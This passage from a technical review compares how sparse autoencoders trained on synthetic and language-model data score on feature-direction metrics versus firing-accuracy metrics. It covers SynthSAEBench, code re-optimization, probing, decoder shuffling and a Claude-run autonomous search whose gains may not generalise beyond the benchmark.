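But the logistic regression probes suggest that the limit is not always the main problem. Like an autoencoder, a probe detects a feature by applying a threshold to a weighted sum, and the probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. The best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Since linear detectors can do much better, most of the autoencoders' errors there must come from what they learned. However, the probes were trained on the correct answers, which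 an autoencoder never has.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap directly with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, three firing per sample. They gave each method the true dictionary, so only the codes could be wrong. An encoder with an extra layer had a coefficient correlation nearly 10% higher than the ordinary encoder's, and optimizing the codes for each sample did best. In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and the correct codes as training targets, the more complex encoders led by slightly more.

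These gaps are hard to interpret because the planted coefficients took both signs. A latent that reproduces every positive coefficient exactly and outputs zero for the negative ones has a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. Any method that could use negative coefficients would therefore have had an advantage unrelated to how well it searched.

More powerful encoders also have more freedom to reconstruct samples in the wrong way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how much the planted features overlapped by varying the number of dimensions in their benchmark. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, explained more variance, but its direction scores and F1 fell. It improved the reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between features.

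O'Neill and colleagues found no sign of this drawback on GPT-2. They had a language model explain each latent and then use the explanation to predict where the latent would fire. The median F1 of these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with an extra layer, and around 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and a method that optimized each code. They attributed the optimization method's lower score to poor tuning.

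### Re-optimizing the codes of trained autoencoders

Choi and colleagues separated the two sources of error on a larger scale. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 firing per sample, and trained autoencoders on a million samples. They then kept each trained decoder fixed and replaced the encoder's codes with codes computed by 50 steps of FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all of a sample's coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Because the directions stay the same, any change in the coefficient correlation comes from the codes.

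| Autoencoder | Planted directions | Mean matched cosine | Coefficient correlation, encoder | Coefficient correlation, re-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
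| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the first row, the directions are almost perfect but the codes are clearly worse, and re-optimizing the codes removes most of the difference. The ReLU encoder's errors were probably largely in which latents fired on each sample. The planted coefficients were all fairly close to 1, so a latent that fired on exactly the right samples would have a correlation of about 0.94 even if the coefficient sizes were shuffled at random among those samples. The encoder also fired 67.4 latents per sample for 60 planted features, so with one feature per latent, at least 11% of those firings must have been false positives.

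Shrinkage from the L1 penalty can't explain the gap either. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change correlation, and TopK, which has no L1 penalty, improved from 0.862 to 0.947.

Better codes did not help when the dictionary was bad. With the most planted directions, TopK's cosine of 0.181 is near chance and its coefficient correlation is only 0.023, so a better search has almost nothing to find. The failure is easier to see in the coefficient correlation, because its chance level is near zero when directions determine the pairs.

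Uneven firing rates had a similar effect. Choi and colleagues ranked the features at random and made their firing rates proportional to 1/rank^β. At β = 0 all features are equally common. At β = 1, with 3,072 features, the six most common ones fire on every sample and the rarest on about 0.2%. These are the results for 3,072 planted directions:

| β | ReLU, cosine | ReLU, correlation (re-optimized) | TopK, cosine | TopK, correlation (re-optimized) |
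|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.833 (0.975) | 0.982 | 0.862 (0.947) |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.832 (0.954) | 0.943 | 0.791 (0.910) |
| 0.7 | 0.702 | 0.564 (0.605) | 0.886 | 0.716 (0.816) |
| 1 | 0.334 | 0.182 (0.207) | 0.755 | 0.578 (0.649) |

TopK did better with uneven rates and ReLU with larger dictionaries, so neither is better in general. For the features that fire on every sample, any latent that always fires has a perfect F1, and only the correlation can show whether the latent follows the feature's strength.

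### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same kind of test and concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the same decoder made little difference, and the coefficient correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. A method that used FISTA to learn its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems, and FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95.

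This fits the lower rows of Choi and colleagues' results, where the directions were poor. With 5,000 planted features and ten firing per sample, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found matched cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35. Precision was 0.009 for ReLU, 0.005 for JumpReLU and 0.03 for TopK. Random firing would give 0.002, so TopK's precision was 15 times chance, but 97% of its firings were still wrong.

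Their TopK autoencoder with 100 planted features is closer to Choi and colleagues' first row. The autoencoder's matched cosine was 0.93, but only 49% of the latents it fired were correct. Together, the two papers suggest that better codes help little until the directions are mostly right.

Poor codes during training can also cause poor directions, since training updates the decoder using the codes the encoder supplies. Choi and colleagues' own method therefore optimizes the codes throughout training. After choosing which latents fire, it recalculates their coefficients without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage. It recovered the directions and the coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and β.

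The recalculation matters even though uniform shrinkage would not affect the coefficient correlation. On Pythia-160M, the researchers trained a version with neither the recalculation nor the penalty on similar directions. In that version, 9,767 of the 12,288 latents died and the dictionary explained 69% of the variance. Adding the recalculation left no dead latents and raised the explained variance to 92%. With 12,288 latents, the full method took nearly 60 times as long as a ReLU encoder to compute a code.

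## When direction scores and firing scores disagree

A dictionary can have nearly perfect directions and still fire at the wrong times. This affects a comparison of methods only if direction scores and firing scores rank dictionaries differently. The largest test so far comes from SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, and later work that reuses it. In those results, the two kinds of score are mostly highest for the same architecture, but at different levels of code sparsity.

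### How the benchmark works

SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions start random, and 100 optimization steps reduce the overlap between them. The most common feature fires on about 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%. An average of 34 features fire per sample.

About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. At most one of four siblings fires at a time, and a child's coefficient grows with its parent's. The generator also makes some unrelated features slightly more or less likely to fire together.

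Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents: L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. They trained each autoencoder on 200 million samples, with target L0 values between 15 and 45 and five different random starting points at each value. L1 and JumpReLU control sparsity through a penalty, which they adjusted during training to reach the target L0 so they could compare all five architectures at the same sparsity.

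### Which architecture wins

Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest mean matched cosine and the highest F1 (about 0.88 at its peak), although they reconstructed the samples poorly. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but did badly on both recovery scores. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly throughout. An experimenter using either recovery score would therefore choose Matryoshka, and would be misled only by relying on reconstruction.

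Choi and colleagues found a similar conflict with a different generator. With 12,288 planted features, their TopK autoencoder explained 40% of the variance and their ReLU autoencoder 27%, but the ReLU autoencoder recovered both the directions and the coefficients better.

The best autoencoder F1 in SynthSAEBench was well below the 0.974 of supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this can't be because the features aren't directions, since they built the data from directions. That is a common explanation when autoencoders do badly on language models.

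They also varied the overlap, correlations, firing rates and depth of the hierarchy, and the overall pattern stayed the same. The main exception was that when they made the coefficients more variable, mean matched cosine rose and F1 fell for every architecture. With the most variable coefficients, the L1 autoencoders had the best directions. If Matryoshka kept its usual lead on F1 in this setting, different architectures would rank first on the two scores.

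Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that large coefficients make a feature's direction easier to find, while small ones are hard to distinguish from interference. Part of the fall in F1 may also come from how they label firings. They draw each coefficient from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5 and replace negative values with zero, but still label the feature as firing in those cases. At the largest standard deviation, 10, about a third of the labelled firings would have a coefficient of zero. No detector could find those, so even one that made no other errors would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.8.

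### How sparse should the codes be?

Raising L0 in SynthSAEBench increased recall and lowered precision. Chanin measured both recovery scores on 35 autoencoders, one for each of the five architectures at seven values of L0. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every architecture except Matryoshka, where it peaked at around 25 to 30. Mean matched cosine rose gently or levelled off, and stayed above 0.55. Choosing L0 by F1 would therefore give the sparsest setting for four of the architectures, while choosing it by mean matched cosine would often give one of the densest.

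Chanin explains that mean matched cosine tolerates extra firings as long as the encoder can still tell when a feature is present. But the formula doesn't contain the encoder at all. Suppose we keep the directions of dictionary A, whose perfect code has an L0 of 0.4, and change only how readily its latents fire:

| L0 | Precision | Recall | F1 | MMCS and mean matched cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
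| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

In a trained autoencoder, L0 can affect the direction scores only by changing what the decoder learns. These scores might improve as L0 rises, because in the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, every latent absorbed parts of other features when too few latents were allowed to fire.

The benchmark's firing rates also limit how well a dense code can do. The 12,288 features that a dictionary of 4,096 latents leaves out account for at least 6 of the 34 feature firings per sample. Even if each latent detected every firing of a different feature, at most about 28 latent firings per sample would be correct. At an L0 of 45, at least 17 latent firings per sample, or 38% of the total, would be false alarms.

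This doesn't explain why F1 already falls between 15 and 25. One likely reason is that the benchmark averages F1 over latents, including those for rare features, and extra false alarms lower the precision of those latents most. Shi and colleagues conclude from Chanin's results that the best sparsity can depend on which part of recovery the experimenter measures, even for the same generator.

### Accurate firing with tilted directions

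The follow-up post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026) describes leaving the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to improve autoencoders on SynthSAEBench. Claude repeatedly proposed a change, trained an autoencoder and wrote up the result, with occasional suggestions from one of the benchmark's creators. One change it found was an encoder that uses the error in its first reconstruction to correct the code. Together, the changes raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the supervised probes, but mean matched cosine rose only from 0.78 to 0.84.

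A reader asked how latents could fire at the right times and still have misaligned directions. To find out how much better the directions could get, the researcher trained a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true coefficients, and it reached a mean matched cosine of about 0.87. Claude's changes had closed about two thirds of the gap between 0.78 and 0.87, so the directions had improved more than it appears from the raw scores.

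We can see why a decoder might learn tilted directions from perfect codes by looking at a parent feature f whose four children have no latents. Suppose the features are perpendicular, and one child always fires with the parent, each of them a quarter of the time and with the same coefficient as the parent. The decoder column that minimizes the squared error points along

f + ¼(g1 + g2 + g3 + g4),

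where g1 to g4 are the directions of the children. Its cosine is 0.894 with the parent and 0.224 with each child. This situation should be common in the benchmark. Of the 2,048 features at the grandchild level, about 1,700 have no children among the 4,096 most frequent features.

The next table gives scores for the tilted column and an exact copy of f. The MMCS for the exact copy is calculated by assuming that each child's best cosine is only 0.13, the chance level.

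| Column for the parent's latent | F1 of the latent | Matched cosine | MMCS over parent and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly along f | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Tilted towards the children | 1 | 0.894 | 0.36 |

F1 doesn't distinguish the two columns, matched cosine ranks the exact one higher, and MMCS ranks the tilted one higher. Matched cosine gives the right order for a researcher who wants to steer a model with f alone.

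Firing can also improve while the directions stay the same. Another reader reported an F1 of 0.989 using a method that Claude agents had found. After the encoder produces a code, the method checks each firing latent and switches it off if removing it would barely worsen the reconstruction. The decoder doesn't change, so this step doesn't affect MMCS or mean matched cosine.

These gains may not carry over to other data. The researcher suspected that Claude had tuned the autoencoder too closely to one synthetic model, and the new encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the benchmark. A commenter added that automated searches like this often pick up random variation because they try so many ideas against the same test.

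### What probing measures

Chanin mainly wanted to check SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. These tests don't need planted features, so Chanin built versions of them for the synthetic data and compared their results with both recovery scores.

One of the tests, sparse probing, trains a logistic regression to detect a concept from the k latents most informative about it. In the synthetic version, the concepts are planted features or combinations of them, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The table gives rank correlations across the 35 autoencoders for concepts built from the 4,096 most frequent features. The table also includes targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which trains a separate probe for each of four sibling features. TPP removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this degrades that probe than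 the other three.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with mean matched cosine | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, single features | 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Probing, combinations | 4 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
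| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Probing follows the direction score more closely, which is surprising because probing uses only the codes. According to Chanin, this happens because a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent. If a latent fires weakly on thousands of samples without its feature, the threshold can exclude those firings, but F1 counts each one as a false positive.

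Probing also penalizes false positives less because Chanin used equal numbers of samples with and without the feature. A latent that catches every occurrence of a feature and fires on 1% of the other samples is 99.5% accurate on balanced data, however rare the feature is. Its F1, as shown earlier, is 0.17 when the feature occurs in one sample in a thousand.

This helps explain why probing accuracy reaches its limit so early. With 16 latents and single features, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on accuracy, while mean matched cosine ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Such small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for ranking autoencoders, so the correlations in the third row deserve little weight.

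Chanin counted a test as successful if it followed either recovery score. That is lenient, because TPP with 500 latents removed rises with one score and falls with the other. Chanin advises against TPP anyway, partly because this version's results got worse while autoencoders were being trained on a language model. But a researcher who validates a new test against only one recovery score could approve a test that does badly on the other.

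### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin also deliberately damaged an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. The autoencoder had about 16,000 latents and was trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Chanin shuffled its decoder columns, so each latent fired exactly as before but wrote another latent's direction. For comparison, Chanin tested an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0.

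| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

In the automated interpretability test, one language model describes when a latent fires, and another uses the description to predict when the latent will fire on new text. Like probing, this test doesn't use the decoder, so shuffling has no effect. RAVEL tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact in a model's output, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as the city's language. For this to work, the decoder must write the right direction when a latent's coefficient changes. After shuffling, the RAVEL score was no better than with random weights.

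Shuffling A's decoder produces the same kind of fault as in dictionary E. Direction scores and probing both miss it, even when used together, because neither tests which direction belongs to which firing pattern. Matching pairs by direction and then scoring their firing would reveal the fault, as would intervening on the model the way RAVEL does.

The raw probing scores in the last column can be misleading because random weights already reach 0.744. Only the 0.114 by which the original's score of 0.858 exceeds that level is evidence of learning.

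### Latents that can steer but not monitor

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such faults one feature at a time. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. The network kept 22 features, whose directions Bal could read from its weights, and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders on the compressed samples and counted a feature as recovered if a latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's direction.

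In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded one, 17 of the 22 did, including some with cosines above 0.999.

Bal identifies two causes. In the degraded autoencoder, which used TopK, some latents pointed in the right direction but never fired because other latents always had the k largest activations. The other cause also affects good autoencoders. A network can save space by storing two features in opposite directions, f and −f. A latent along f then fires only for the first feature, but the absolute cosine counts it as a match for both, whereas the plain cosine would count only the first.

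For five such pairs, removing the latent had no effect on the second feature, because the latent was not firing, so it was useless for monitoring that feature. But moving the activations along the latent's direction, with the sign reversed, still steered the second feature very precisely.

Researchers who add a feature to a model's activations need a good direction score, preferably one that matches latents one-to-one, because adding a feature doesn't use the encoder. Those who monitor a model, or read latents to find out what a text contains, need good precision and recall. Those who edit a model by removing a latent need good direction and firing scores, because the latent must fire before it can be removed, and its direction determines what the edit removes.

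Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

Choi and colleagues propose using agreement between training runs to estimate both kinds of recovery indirectly when there are no planted features. Across their synthetic tests, this agreement correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. But the tests ranged from near-perfect recovery to near-total failure, so agreement may be much less reliable for ranking dictionaries of similar quality.

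### An unresolved conflict over Matryoshka

The main evidence in favour of Matryoshka comes from one benchmark and an overlapping group of authors. As mentioned earlier, Korznikov and colleagues found the lowest MMCS for Matryoshka on the same benchmark. Their full results are:

| Architecture | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | MMCS, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
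| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The choice of score could explain only part of this. Suppose Korznikov and colleagues used as many latents as planted features, as they did in their own synthetic test. At an L0 of 100, Matryoshka's mean matched cosine could then be no higher than its MMCS of 0.375. Latents that each represent two features might inflate TopK's MMCS, but such a latent typically has a cosine of at most about 0.76 with each feature. For TopK's MMCS to reach 0.825, at least 28% of the features would still need an exact latent of their own. Even then, TopK's mean matched cosine would be about 0.55, well above Matryoshka's.

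But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. Among the architectures that both papers tested, JumpReLU and BatchTopK beat Matryoshka by much smaller margins. Shared latents could explain those margins, as could differences in dictionary size or training. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how Matryoshka autoencoders revive dead latents and found that this improved them, especially at low L0.

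Small changes to the generator can affect conclusions. Chanin repeated part of the audit on three variants of the benchmark, with only five trained autoencoders for each. The correlation between mean matched cosine and another SAEBench test, which measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association from a probe, ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so which settings are realistic is unclear.

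None of these studies reports all three of MMCS, mean matched cosine and F1 for the same dictionaries. Reporting them together would show whether the conflicting results on Matryoshka come from the choice of score or from the training. This would take almost no extra work, because anyone who computes mean matched cosine already has the table of cosines that MMCS needs.
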